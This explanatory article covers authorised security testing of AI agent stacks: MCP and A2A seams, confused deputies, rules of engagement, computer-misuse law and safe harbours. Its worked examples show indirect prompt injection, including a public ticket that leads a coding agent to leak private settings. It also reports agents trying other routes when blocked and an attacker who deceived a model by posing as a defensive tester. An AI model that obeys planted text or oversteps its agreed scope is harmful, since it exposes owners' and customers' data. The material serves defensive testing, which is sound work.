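# Security testing of AI agent stacks: finding seams, proving exploits and using authorised ranges

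## Agent stacks, seams and security testing

Security testing of AI agent stacks is the authorised search for weaknesses in systems where AI programs take actions, such as reading email, querying databases, changing code and passing work to one another. Most of the methods come from ordinary computer security. The faults are often less familiar, because every part can work as its maker intended while the system as a whole still carries out a stranger's request with the owner's permissions.

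### One company, two agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. If a software company adds one to its help page as a chatbot, it can explain how refunds work but cannot issue them. To let the model take actions, the company gives it tools, which are functions it can call to search the customer database, send an email or open a file. An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools over many steps.

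The harness is the software between the model and its tools. It offers the tools to the model, runs the actions and records them. The model does not query the database directly. It writes a request, and the harness runs the query and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the task ends. The company's instructions, the customer's message and the contents of any opened file therefore all reach the model as text.

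Suppose the company runs two agents. Its support agent reads tickets, looks up accounts, drafts replies and keeps notes on past cases in a memory store. Its code agent reads the source code, runs tests and proposes changes. When a ticket describes a bug, the support agent sends a summary to the code agent. The company's agent stack consists of the two agents, their tools, memory, configuration and credentials, and the software that runs them.

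Developers usually connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, because wiring each agent to each tool by hand is tedious. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes MCP as the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. In July 2026 the project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. Downloads are a poor measure of how many systems are running, but Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) also reports over 950 MCP servers in the directory for its Claude products.

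An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data, such as access to a ticket system. The application that contains or calls the model is the host, and it opens a separate client for each server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host enforces those boundaries. However, the host also gathers what the servers return and puts it before the model, so a sentence from the ticket system can still influence a call to the code repository. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, developers should treat tool descriptions as untrusted unless they trust the server, but the protocol itself cannot enforce such principles.

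The July 2026 version of the protocol dropped built-in sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls can now issue a handle, which the model passes back as an argument. SecurityWeek judged that the overhaul shifts critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

Agent-to-agent delegation means one agent hands a task to another, as the support agent does with a bug. Within one company, a shared queue may be enough. Across companies, agents can use Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google launched in April 2025. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains that an agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks to it without a human brokering the exchange. The first stable version, released in March 2026, added signed cards. A signature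 lets the receiver verify the identity of the agent behind the card, but gives no assurance about the text that agent later sends.

### Seams, planted instructions and confused deputies

A seam is a point where one part of the stack accepts data, instructions or authority from another. The bug summary crosses a seam when the support agent, which wrote it from a customer's ticket, passes it to the code agent as a task. This turns an outsider's words into an internal work order, even though neither agent has malfunctioned.

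Indirect prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, which the agent then treats as an instruction. For example, a customer might attach a log file containing a line addressed to any AI system that opens it. A human clerk would ignore the line, but an agent may act on it because the model receives it as text like everything else. Corgea's *Securing Model Context Protocol (MCP) Servers*, a security vendor's guide, says the danger exists in any workflow that reads untrusted content and then acts, and that tools make the injection worse than it would be in a chatbot.

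The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a story, nearly true by Hardy's account, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. Staff gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so it could record statistics on its use. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let the output replace the billing records.

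Hardy could not find a faulty part. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and it "became wrong" when somebody granted the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose. He concluded that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and had no way to keep them apart. He proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user without the right to write to the billing file would have had no such reference to give the compiler, and the file's name alone would have been useless.

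The support agent is in the same position as the compiler. It serves every customer, so it can open every customer's records. If someone asks for another account's invoice, and the database checks only whether the agent may read it, that person gets the invoice. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists the confused deputy among the attacks that MCP developers should expect.

Injection and the confused deputy often occur together, but it helps a tester to keep them separate. Injection is about how an instruction gets in, while the confused deputy is about whose authority is used to carry it out. Tymshare lost its billing file without any injected instruction, and an injected agent with no authority can produce only bad text. When an attack depends on both, fixing either one may stop it.

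### Four activities that people confuse

A vulnerability scan automatically compares a system with a catalogue of known weaknesses. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that scanners depend on stored signatures, raise many false alarms, miss many real flaws and need people to interpret the results. On the help-desk stack, a scan might find an outdated library in the harness. It would probably miss the hand-off between the two agents, which matches no signature because each side works as designed.

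A penetration test tries to exploit the weaknesses it finds. A bulletin on the same guide, NIST (2008), places penetration testing among the techniques that validate a weakness, whereas a scan only identifies a potential one. According to the guide, validation aims to prove that a vulnerability exists and to demonstrate what it exposes. The guide also rates validation as the riskiest part of an assessment, because these techniques have more potential than others to affect the target. This risk matters even more for agent stacks, where a successful test may send a real email or change a real repository.

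NIST defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated adversarial attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. Under NIST's guidance on security controls, in the copy at myctrl.tools, these exercises can include deception by email, telephone and personal conversation as well as technical attacks. A red team might try to get fraudulent refunds by manipulating a company's AI support agent, deceiving an employee, or both, and it would learn whether anyone noticed. AI developers use "red teaming" far more loosely, for anything from an afternoon of writing hostile prompts to a full penetration test, so a buyer should ask what the seller will do.

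All three can treat the agent stack as the target. In an evaluation of a model's hacking ability, the agent is instead the attacker, and the target is a purpose-built practice system. The task is often a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent must reach a hidden piece of information. The result measures how well the model can attack other systems. A company can't use it to judge whether its own support agent is safe to deploy, because a model that scores poorly as an attacker may still be part of a badly exposed stack.

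These kinds of testing overlap in practice. Penetration testers can hand part of their work to an agent, which then attacks the systems the test covers. An evaluation of hacking ability needs a harness, tools and usually some network connection, so the evaluators are running an agent stack of their own, and its seams are worth testing before the exercise starts.

### Why single replies are not enough

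The simplest way to test a language model is to send it a hostile message and grade the answer. This covers much of the risk for a chatbot, because a bad answer does harm only if a person acts on it, but an agent may act on a bad answer itself.

In the log file example, the support agent reads the planted line, thanks the customer, promises a fix and forwards a summary containing the planted request to the code agent. A grader who sees only the reply to the customer passes the test. Any damage would appear in another agent's actions, perhaps the next day if the request went into the memory store first. An alarming reply can also make a problem look much more serious than it is, if the agent's harness blocks the dangerous action.

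A tool that seems safe alone can become unsafe when combined with another, according to a practitioners' account published by Mondaq. Reading any customer's record and sending email are each harmless enough alone, but an agent that can do both could send the records out. The same testers started from an ordinary user's chat window and gained full control of a consumer assistant's own computing environment. They found that its safety rules were text in files that the agent itself could alter. A single-reply test of that product might have recorded a firm refusal and missed that the refusal depended on an editable file. The practitioners sell this kind of testing, so their account is decent evidence that such failures occur but weak evidence of how common they are.

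Repetition is the remaining difficulty. The same input can lead an agent to different actions on different runs, so one safe outcome proves little.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's guide

The most detailed public checklist for this work is the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang et al., 2025), which sorts the threats into twelve categories. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, produced it with the OWASP AI Exchange, a community project on AI security.

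| Category | What the tester checks |
|---|---|
| Authorisation and control hijacking | Whether outsiders can command the agent, and whether temporary permissions lapse |
| Checker out of the loop | Whether the responsible person or program gets an alert and can step in |
| Critical system interaction | Whether the agent passes unsafe commands to machinery or vital digital systems |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | Whether altered or ambiguous instructions change what the agent pursues |
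| Hallucination exploitation | Whether an invented fact passes unchecked into later steps |
| Impact chain and blast radius | How far damage spreads from one compromised agent |
| Knowledge base poisoning | Whether false reference material changes decisions, and whether the team can roll it back |
| Memory and context manipulation | Whether data leak from one session or application into another |
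| Multi-agent exploitation | Whether agents trust each other's messages without good reason |
| Resource and service exhaustion | Whether heavy work or spent quotas bring the service down |
| Supply chain and dependency attacks | Whether a tampered library, tool or service gets in |
| Untraceability | Whether the logs let an investigator reconstruct who did what |

Several of these, such as blast radius and multi-agent exploitation, do not arise in a test of a single reply. The guide also includes tests of particular seams, such as one that checks whether an agent can ignore instructions from one MCP server meant to redirect its use of another.

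Huang and his colleagues deliberately leave out threat modelling, risk ranking and detailed fixes, and they caution that some of the methods are emerging practice and not yet established standards. The sample prompts in the chapter on authorisation are all requests that a user would type directly to the agent, so a tester has to devise separate cases for instructions that arrive inside a ticket or from another agent.

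The guide's age is a smaller problem. The Alliance released it on 28 May 2025, and the Alliance's page showed no revision a year later. (*Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, a third-party summary, gives the date as August 2025.) The guide therefore predates the stable version of A2A and the 2026 overhaul of MCP. Its twelve categories still apply reasonably well, but testers should take protocol details from the current specifications.

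### The order of an engagement

The third-party summary divides the guide's method into preparation, execution, analysis and reporting. For a stack with several owners, it helps to divide the work into smaller steps, namely permission, mapping, reproduction, measurement, reporting and retesting.

Before the testers touch the system, its owners agree to written rules of engagement. The testers then map the stack. For the help desk, this means tracing where a customer's text can go and what each agent can do when it receives it. A route on the map is only a suspected flaw until the testers reproduce it on a replica, with a harmless effect in place of the harmful one. They then repeat the attempt many times to measure how often it works. They send their report to whoever can repair each side of the seam, which may mean two companies.

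The retest runs the same demonstration against the repaired stack. It is worth repeating whenever an agent gains a tool or a permission, because a new permission, granted for a sensible reason, made Tymshare's correct compiler a hazard.

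## What makes a test authorised

A test is authorised when the system's owner has consented to it and the tester stays within the limits the owner set. Suppose someone asks a company's help-desk chat for another customer's invoice and gets it. This is a test if the company hired that person to try and the invoice belongs to a dummy account. If nobody at the company agreed to it, the same exchange may be a crime, even though the logs could be identical.

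A tester's good intentions do not replace the owner's consent. An owner who has agreed to a test can take backups, put someone on call and warn the security team. A well-meaning stranger gives the owner no chance to do this, and if the stranger's request corrupts the database, the damage is the same as if an attacker had sent it. The owner also may not be able to tell a researcher from a thief until one of them gets in touch. The stranger has no right to decide what risks to take with other people's records.

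Good intentions don't determine what a researcher has permission to do, though they can affect what happens to the researcher afterwards. Owners often fail to ask for the tests they need, and outsiders find serious flaws uninvited. This is a good reason for owners to consent publicly and in advance, and for prosecutors to leave careful researchers alone. Some owners and prosecutors now do so.

### Rules of engagement

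Rules of engagement are the written terms of a test. The established account of them is the NIST guide to security testing, which a US government contracting template of May 2025, GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, still lists among its references. Under the guide, an ordinary assessment plan sets out who may test what, and when. Rules of engagement contain the same information and also authorise acts that the organisation's policies usually prohibit, such as attacks that compromise a system. This document therefore gives testers their permission, and they should keep a signed copy.

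The rules start by naming the target systems, which NIST recommends listing by network address or address range. An agent stack needs a more detailed list, because one address may serve several agents and one agent may reach dozens of systems. For the help desk, the list would name both agents, the ticket system, the memory store, the code repository and each MCP server.

Excluded systems need their own list. NIST's example is a payroll database that the organisation considers too important to put at risk, and the guide asks for its name as well as its address. A human tester can read the list and avoid those systems, but an agent chooses each tool call as it goes. In an account on Mondaq, practitioners describe watching an agent respond to blocked routes by trying others without asking whether it should. The company should therefore enforce the exclusions in software before the test begins,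 by withdrawing credentials and restricting outbound network traffic (egress).

NIST wants permitted methods described in enough detail to prevent arguments later. If testers will crack passwords, for instance, the plan should specify how they will obtain them. It should also state prohibited acts unambiguously. The security firm Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* sets a numerical limit of one password attempt per account per hour on domain accounts, which staff use across a company's network. An agent test might need caps on the number of runs and on spending. It might also need a decision on whether testers may write to the memory store, because a note planted there could influence an agent's work long after the test ends.

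NIST recommends that each tester have a separate account, that nobody share an administrator account, and that the organisation disable or delete these accounts when the test ends. Separate accounts let the organisation see who did what. On an agent stack, however, the logs may show only that the support agent opened a record, not who prompted it. The agents in the test therefore need their own credentials, and the harness should record which tester started each run.

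The time window for testing excludes busy periods and planned upgrades. NIST concedes that this makes the test somewhat less realistic, since attackers don't avoid those times. Tests of agents also need a procedure for the end of the window, because a task may still be waiting in the queue between the two agents when the testers log off. Someone then has to cancel the task and restore the memory store.

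Stop conditions are the events that halt a test. According to NIST, the plan should define what counts as an incident and how both sides respond to one. If testers find traces of a real intruder, for example, they need to know whether to stop and who can let them resume. For the help desk, a sensible list would include an email to a real customer, a real customer's record in the output, and any contact with a system outside the agreed scope, which happened in several tests in 2026. A person also needs a way to cut off the agent's tools during a run, because a message telling the agent to stop is only more text for the model to read, and the agent may not act on it.

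The contacts are the people each side can reach during the test, with an alternate for each. NIST also suggests a one- or two-page memorandum that testers can show to staff who challenge them. For an unannounced test, the plan should cover how to handle a report from an employee who notices it, so that the company does not call in an outside incident team over an exercise. Administrators usually recognise test traffic by its source address. This works less well for agents, because the support agent makes its calls from the company's own servers whether a tester or an attacker is using it.

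Real data is the item most likely to cause trouble afterwards. NIST asks for terms on how testers store, send and delete what they collect. If a test could expose personal information, it recommends using invented records on a separate system. An agent copies whatever it reads into its conversation history, and from there the text may reach the harness's logs and the model provider's servers. A promise to delete "test data" should cover those copies too. The practitioners on Mondaq collected internal credentials and private keys to show the impact of their findings. This is persuasive evidence, but it leaves the testers holding working keys. The rules should specify whether a few characters of a key would be enough evidence and who will replace the key.

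When a test turns up something the rules did not foresee, NIST advises testers to follow the rules unless the person who signed them, or whoever is in command, permits a deviation, normally in writing. Testers should also log each action with its time, tool and command, partly so they can show that the test was not to blame for an unrelated fault. The practitioners writing on Mondaq describe getting an agent to write a plan for attacking its own environment. They did not carry out the plan, because the finding was that the agent would write it.

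### Several owners

A company can authorise tests only on systems it has the right to test. Under NIST guidance that predates AI agents, a third party that hosts part of an organisation's network must usually also consent in writing, and the same applies to machines that several organisations share. Agent stacks routinely include third-party or shared systems. The software company with the help desk, for example, may own little more than its instructions, source code and records.

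| Owner | Part of the help-desk stack | Tests that need this owner's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model and the service that runs it | Attempts to get past the provider's safeguards |
| Tool vendor | The hosted ticket system and its MCP server | Attacks on the vendor's code, or on the barriers between its clients |
| Cloud host | The machines and the network | Attempts to break out of a rented machine, or traffic heavy enough to affect other tenants |
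| Business customer | Records and documents in its account | Use of real records, or messages to its staff and agents |

Some vendors publish standing permission for certain tests, so the company doesn't have to negotiate its own. Testing without permission risks a lawsuit. A model provider that sees a stream of hostile prompts may also suspend the account, which would take the real help desk offline.

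The difficulty is greatest at the seams. Suppose the testers want to know whether text from the ticket system can make the code agent misuse the repository. The company's consent covers the instructions and the test accounts, but not an attack on the vendor's server, even if the flaw is there. Agents from other companies add more owners. If the support agent can pass a task to a courier firm's agent, the test may reach the courier's systems without the courier's consent.

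The usual approach is to ask every owner for consent and to use a stand-in for any system whose owner refuses or does not reply. NIST warns that test and production environments usually differ in some ways, which can cause testers to miss vulnerabilities. For example, a fake ticket system that returns tidy text may hide the behaviour that makes the real one dangerous. This is a reason to press for the missing consent, but it doesn't entitle the testers to test the real system without it.

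### Computer-misuse law in three countries

Whether a security test is a crime depends largely on whether it was authorised, so a signed agreement is a contracted tester's best protection. Independent researchers have no such agreement, and their legal position depends much more on where they are.

#### The United States

The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he used for work. The Court held that the Act does not cover people who use their authorised access to data for an improper purpose, as The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022) explains.

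In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Department of Justice (2022) defines such research as access solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, where the researcher uses the findings primarily to make that class of device or service safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owners does not qualify, even if the person calls it research (Legal News, 2022). Prosecutors must also consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) adds that the department will not prosecute most cases in which someone only exceeded a contractual limit on access. This probably covers most researchers who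 break a model provider's terms of use.

The policy guides prosecutors but does not change the statute. *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), from the digital-rights group EFF, points out that companies can still bring civil suits under the Act and that some state anti-hacking laws are broader than the Act. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* warns researchers not to treat the policy as a concrete assurance against liability. The Department of Justice has archived the announcement with a notice that the information may be outdated, so anyone who plans to rely on the policy should check that it still applies.

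The policy does not settle whether an agent's instructions count as a technical barrier. The department's comments on the policy stress such barriers, alongside contractual limits, in judging whether someone exceeded their access. On the help desk, a sentence in the agent's instructions may be the only thing that keeps one customer from seeing another's invoice. A prosecutor could call that sentence a barrier because it is part of how the system works, while a defence lawyer could reply that the customer asked a question and the company's own software answered it. Researchers should avoid tests whose legality depends on which argument a court accepts.

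#### The United Kingdom

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence and has no defence for research in the public interest. A firm with a client's written consent is authorised and can work normally, but good motives do not authorise an independent researcher who has no such consent.

Reform of the Computer Misuse Act has been slow. On 3 December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for researchers who keep to certain safeguards, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records a clause the opposition proposed in February 2026, which would require ministers to review the need for such a defence within a year of another cybersecurity bill becoming law. In May the government included the reform in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative programme.

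The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, citing people briefed on the plans, that the proposed legal defence for researchers would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. A researcher who found a possible vulnerability would have to stop before confirming that it was real. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, and officials put the number of accredited people at around 300, in a workforce of nearly 70,000. The government reportedly worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. That is a fair concern, but critics answer that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have looser rules and no reported difficulty convicting cybercriminals.

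On these terms, the defence would be almost useless for testing agent stacks. Scans rarely find the faults that matter there, and a tester can hardly demonstrate a fault without going beyond discovering it. Researchers would also have to do the tests themselves. According to The Record, the proposals do not address whether an AI agent's work would count, although many firms already use agents for this kind of testing.

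The 1990 Act applies as it stands for now, and the plans to reform it may still improve. The Home Office told The Record that it was refining them, and Computer Weekly reported that the CyberUp Campaign, an industry group, wants a public-interest defence instead. In the summer of 2026, the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* still described the National Security Bill, which is due to carry the reform, as forthcoming. The National Security (State Threats) Bill, which ministers introduced that June, appears to be a separate measure about hostile foreign organisations.

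#### Belgium

Belgium's law of April 2024, which puts the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive into effect, protects researchers who look for flaws without the owner's prior consent, provided that they meet certain conditions. They must have no intent to defraud or harm, and must do no more than is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw. They must report it quickly to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre, with a first notice within 24 hours, and must get the centre's agreement before they publish.

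Unlike the British proposal as The Record describes it, this protection lets a researcher confirm that a flaw exists. But it is unclear what counts as "necessary and proportionate", which is much harder to judge when an agent chooses the steps. If a researcher needed one record to prove a flaw and the agent fetched four hundred, a court might well hold the researcher responsible for the other 399. The protection also applies in only one country, while the parts of a stack may be in several.

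### Safe harbours for AI research

A safe harbour is an organisation's promise not to take action against researchers who follow its rules. It gives outsiders a form of advance consent. GitHub, which hosts software code, promises not to pursue civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith violations of the policy for its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. GitHub can't make this promise for other companies, so before it passes even anonymous details of a report to another affected company, it seeks that company's own commitment not to take legal action.

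AI research had less of this protection than ordinary security research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) complains that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. Losing an account can end a researcher's work on a hosted model, even without a lawsuit.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and others proposed that AI developers promise not to sue over good-faith research and protect researchers from account suspension. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre called it "a voluntary commitment", so it binds only developers that adopt it. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found no major developer of foundation models that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

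HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others, then published standard wording, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on 20 January 2026. The company describes it as a shared framework for authorising tests of AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, HackerOne meant to build on the Justice Department's policy and on its own earlier safe harbour for security research. The new text also covers unintended behaviour by an AI system, which an ordinary bug bounty might not treat as a security flaw.

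HackerOne's framework is also voluntary. An organisation that adopts one of the company's statements declares good-faith research to be authorised and, in the words of HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, "protected from legal action by them". This promise binds only the organisation. A criminal case would depend on whether the test was authorised, and the declaration supplies that authorisation, but only for systems the organisation controls. If a researcher tests the help-desk agent under the organisation's safe harbour and the agent reaches into the ticket vendor's server, the vendor has made no such promise. Prosecutors haven't either, although a public statement of consent would make a case harder to bring.

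### How model providers tell testers from attackers

Testers increasingly use AI models to do their work, so model providers have to decide whom to help. A request to find the weak points in a login page reads the same whether it comes from a security team or an attacker. Anthropic reported one such deception in November 2025, when hackers backed by the Chinese state turned the company's coding tool on about thirty organisations. The hackers had falsely told the model that they were doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm.

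Anyone can claim to be an authorised tester, so some providers check the claim outside the conversation. Under a verified-access programme, a customer proves their identity and describes their work, and the provider then relaxes some of the model's refusals for that account while continuing to monitor it. OpenAI introduced one, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Tying the work to a name discourages abuse and lets the provider withdraw access, but it cannot show that the owner of a particular target has agreed to a test. A verified tester who attacks a system outside the agreed scope is still acting without authorisation, and a model cannot reliably detect this from the conversation alone.

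Providers can wrongly pass an attacker, who then gets a capable tool with fewer restraints, or wrongly fail a defender, who loses help with legitimate work. Small firms, students and researchers abroad are likely to find the paperwork hardest. In his talk, Longpre described a similar imbalance in AI research, where explicit permission came only through companies' selective access programmes and researchers without elite standing feared losing their accounts.

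For everyone outside these programmes, the model has to judge the request itself. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers and other clients, measures that judgement. Graders first rate what the user asked for from the prompt alone, because the more dangerous the answer is, the more malicious the prompt looks. They then rate how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Working code brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user no longer has to write the code and only has to aim it at a target.

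The two scores together set the severity. If the model writes a working scanner, Scale records a medium finding when the user wants to check their own code and a critical one when the user named a target. Graders ignore the claim "I am a penetration tester" and score what the user asks for. They also score a conversation as a whole, since attackers split a job into pieces that look harmless separately. To catch excessive caution, the team writes one topic in four ways and checks that the model becomes more careful as the risk rises. Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

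In September 2026 Scale tested six models on 1,849 single-message prompts, which people had written to cover eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged each answer, marking it as a violation if it was geared towards attack and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did worst, with violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

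These figures measure only one of the two errors, so a model that refused every request would score zero and still be useless to a tester. The prompts were also single messages, while Scale itself recommends testing a model as attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs code over many steps. The gap between the open and closed models is still large enough to matter for policy. Oathout and colleagues argue that a closed model protects no one by refusing to tell a developer how a port scanner (a program that looks for open connections on a network) works, because an attacker can turn to a more permissive model. The argument is convincing for such common knowledge, but it is weaker for the most capable closed models if they can do things that no downloadable model can. In that case, the provider has better reason to ask who the customer is.

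## Mapping the stack to find seams

Once the owners have signed the rules of engagement, the testers work out what the stack contains and how its parts connect, a step called reconnaissance. An attacker has to do this from outside by guessing and probing, but authorised testers can ask for the configuration files, source code and logs, and can interview the engineers who built the stack. This is quicker than probing, and safer because reading a configuration file can't accidentally trigger an action such as emailing a customer.

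### Taking the inventory

The testers first list the components. Engineers readily name their agents and main tools, so a checklist helps most with the parts they forget. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) supplies a good one. It divides agents in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine, into a model, a harness, tools, skills, the model's current context, files, a message gateway and a scheduler. A skill is a packaged set of instructions for a kind of task, sometimes including programs. The scheduler is easy to overlook because it starts runs at set times. If a nightly job has an agent reread a shared folder, the agent will read whatever a stranger has left there, even though nobody sent it a message.

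The testers then record what each component can read, what it can write and what else it can do. They should go by its permissions rather than its purpose, because an agent that only labels tickets may hold a token that also lets it delete them. Shared storage needs its own entry because one agent can influence another by writing a file that the other reads, even if the two never exchange messages.

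The testers also record whose credentials each action uses. An agent that looks up every customer's records through one shared account, rather than each customer's own login, is a possible confused deputy. Pirch and colleagues point out that an OpenClaw-style agent needs keys for its model, logins for the user's services and access to local files. Its inventory entry may therefore list several accounts. A stolen copy of the inventory would already help an attacker, so it should name the accounts and their permissions but leave out the passwords and keys.

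The next step is to find the files and messages that each agent trusts. In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) sort the files around AI coding agents into four groups. Both work at Google, and their examples come from files that people submitted to its malware-scanning service, VirusTotal.

| Group | Typical files | An example from VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|
| What executes | Project settings that start commands or set up a workspace | A task file, read when a user opens the project folder, that led to the download and running of outside code |
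| What instructs | Standing instructions and skills | A skill with instructions to send out the user's keys under the pretext of maintenance |
| What connects | Settings for tools, services and permissions | Two settings files that routed a coding agent's traffic through a third party |
| What extends | Add-ons for editors and browsers | An editor extension that contained a known piece of political protest software |

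For every file in these groups, the testers note who can change it and whether anyone reviews the change. Several of the examples went undetected for days or weeks because a malicious settings file can be valid, so a conventional virus scan is little help. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend Google's own AI-based scanner, but the grouping is useful without it.

The four groups describe a developer's machine and don't cover everything a help desk depends on. The testers therefore keep a second list for messages and stored text, including tickets, notes in the memory store, tasks from other agents and tool descriptions from MCP servers.

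Finally, the testers check the map against normal runs. They give the stack ordinary work, such as a billing question or a bug report, and add to the map any connection in the harness's log that is missing from it.

A connection that doesn't appear in the log should stay on the map, because a few runs that don't use it are weak evidence about which tools the model could choose. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) used requests written to lead agents through particular sequences of tools. With the first drafts of those requests, the agents completed the sequence in only 27% of runs. Since agents often miss a route even when a request is designed to make them take it, a tester can't rule the route out after watching an agent answer three billing questions.

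### Turning the inventory into a graph

A list of components does not show how they connect. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that automatically inventory agent software, using 100 real projects. The longest inventory had 3,615 entries, but most were models and software packages, and it included no agents or links between components. The paper's own program, also called AgentFlow, listed 2,295 components and 1,008 links. This shorter inventory is more useful to a tester, who needs to know which agent can use which tool.

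Testers record the links as a directed graph. Each agent, store and outside system is a node, and an arrow, called an edge, runs from one node to another if content or a command can pass that way. The arrow follows the content, so when an agent reads a file, the edge runs from the file to the agent, even though the agent started the exchange. Testers label each edge with what crosses it, whose credential is used and what check the content or command has to pass.

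The testers then mark the sources and sinks. A source is a place where an outsider can put content, such as a ticket form or a web page that an agent might read. A sink is an action with consequences, such as sending data out or running code.

Testers also assign a trust level to the content on each edge of the map. Maps most often go wrong at this step, because a message can seem as trustworthy as its sender. Content should keep the trust level of its least trusted source until it passes a check that could have stopped something harmful. If an agent summarises a public ticket, for example, the summary may still contain a request from the stranger who wrote it, so it deserves no more trust than the ticket.

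A seam is worth testing when low-trust content reaches a higher-authority component without a check. A route from a source to a sink through such a seam is a candidate path until someone proves that it works with a controlled reproduction on a replica.

### From a public ticket to a public channel

Suppose the software company splits its help desk among three agents. A triage agent reads tickets, which anyone can file, and writes jobs into a shared task file. A coding agent reads the task file and the company's private repository, does the work and writes a summary. A messenger agent posts these summaries to a public channel where customers follow progress.

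The graph has six edges and seven nodes: the public tickets, the triage agent, the task file, the coding agent, the private repository, the messenger agent and the public channel.

| Edge | What crosses | Credential | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tickets → triage agent | Text from anyone | Triage agent's ticket account | Spam filter |
| Triage agent → task file | A job based on the ticket | Triage agent's write permission | Only the triage agent may write |
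| Task file → coding agent | The job | Coding agent's read permission | None on the text |
| Private repository → coding agent | Source code and settings | Coding agent's repository token | The token must be valid |
| Coding agent → messenger agent | A summary of the work | Coding agent's internal account | Only the coding agent may send |
| Messenger agent → public channel | The posted summary | Company's posting account | The account must be valid |

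The tickets are the source, and posting to the channel is the sink. Five of the six edges join them:

public tickets → triage agent → task file → coding agent → messenger agent → public channel

A stranger files a ticket about a real bug and adds a request that the progress update include some private settings. The triage agent reads the ticket (edge one) and writes a job that keeps the request as part of the bug's description (edge two). The coding agent reads the job (edge three), looks up the settings in the repository and includes them in its summary. The messenger agent receives the summary (edge four) and posts it in the public channel (edge five), where the stranger, who never had access to the repository, reads the settings.

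The most important seam is between the task file and the coding agent, which is authorised to read private code. Everything in the file looks like internal work because only the triage agent can write to it, but public text reaches the file with no check on its content except a spam filter.

Reviewing each component on its own would reveal few problems. The triage agent is supposed to turn tickets into jobs, and those jobs should include the customer's requests. The task file has tight write permissions. The coding agent needs the repository to fix bugs, and it did what the job described. The messenger agent posted another agent's summary to the channel it was built to serve. Almost all the checks concern identity, and every identity was correct. Nobody checked whether the job came from an outsider's text or whether the summary contained private material, because each team could reasonably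 assume that another team was responsible.

The same thing can happen inside a single agent. Wu and colleagues describe a user asking an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step is a sensible part of the task, but together they run a stranger's code on the user's machine.

The sixth edge, from the repository to the coding agent, supplies the secret, although it is not on the path from the tickets. Without this edge, the stranger could at most get their own words published under the company's name. If the path from the tickets were removed instead, the coding agent might still accidentally include a private detail in a summary, but no outsider could ask for one. Testers should therefore look for nodes where an outsider's instructions and private data meet, such as the coding agent in this example.

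### Choosing which paths to test first

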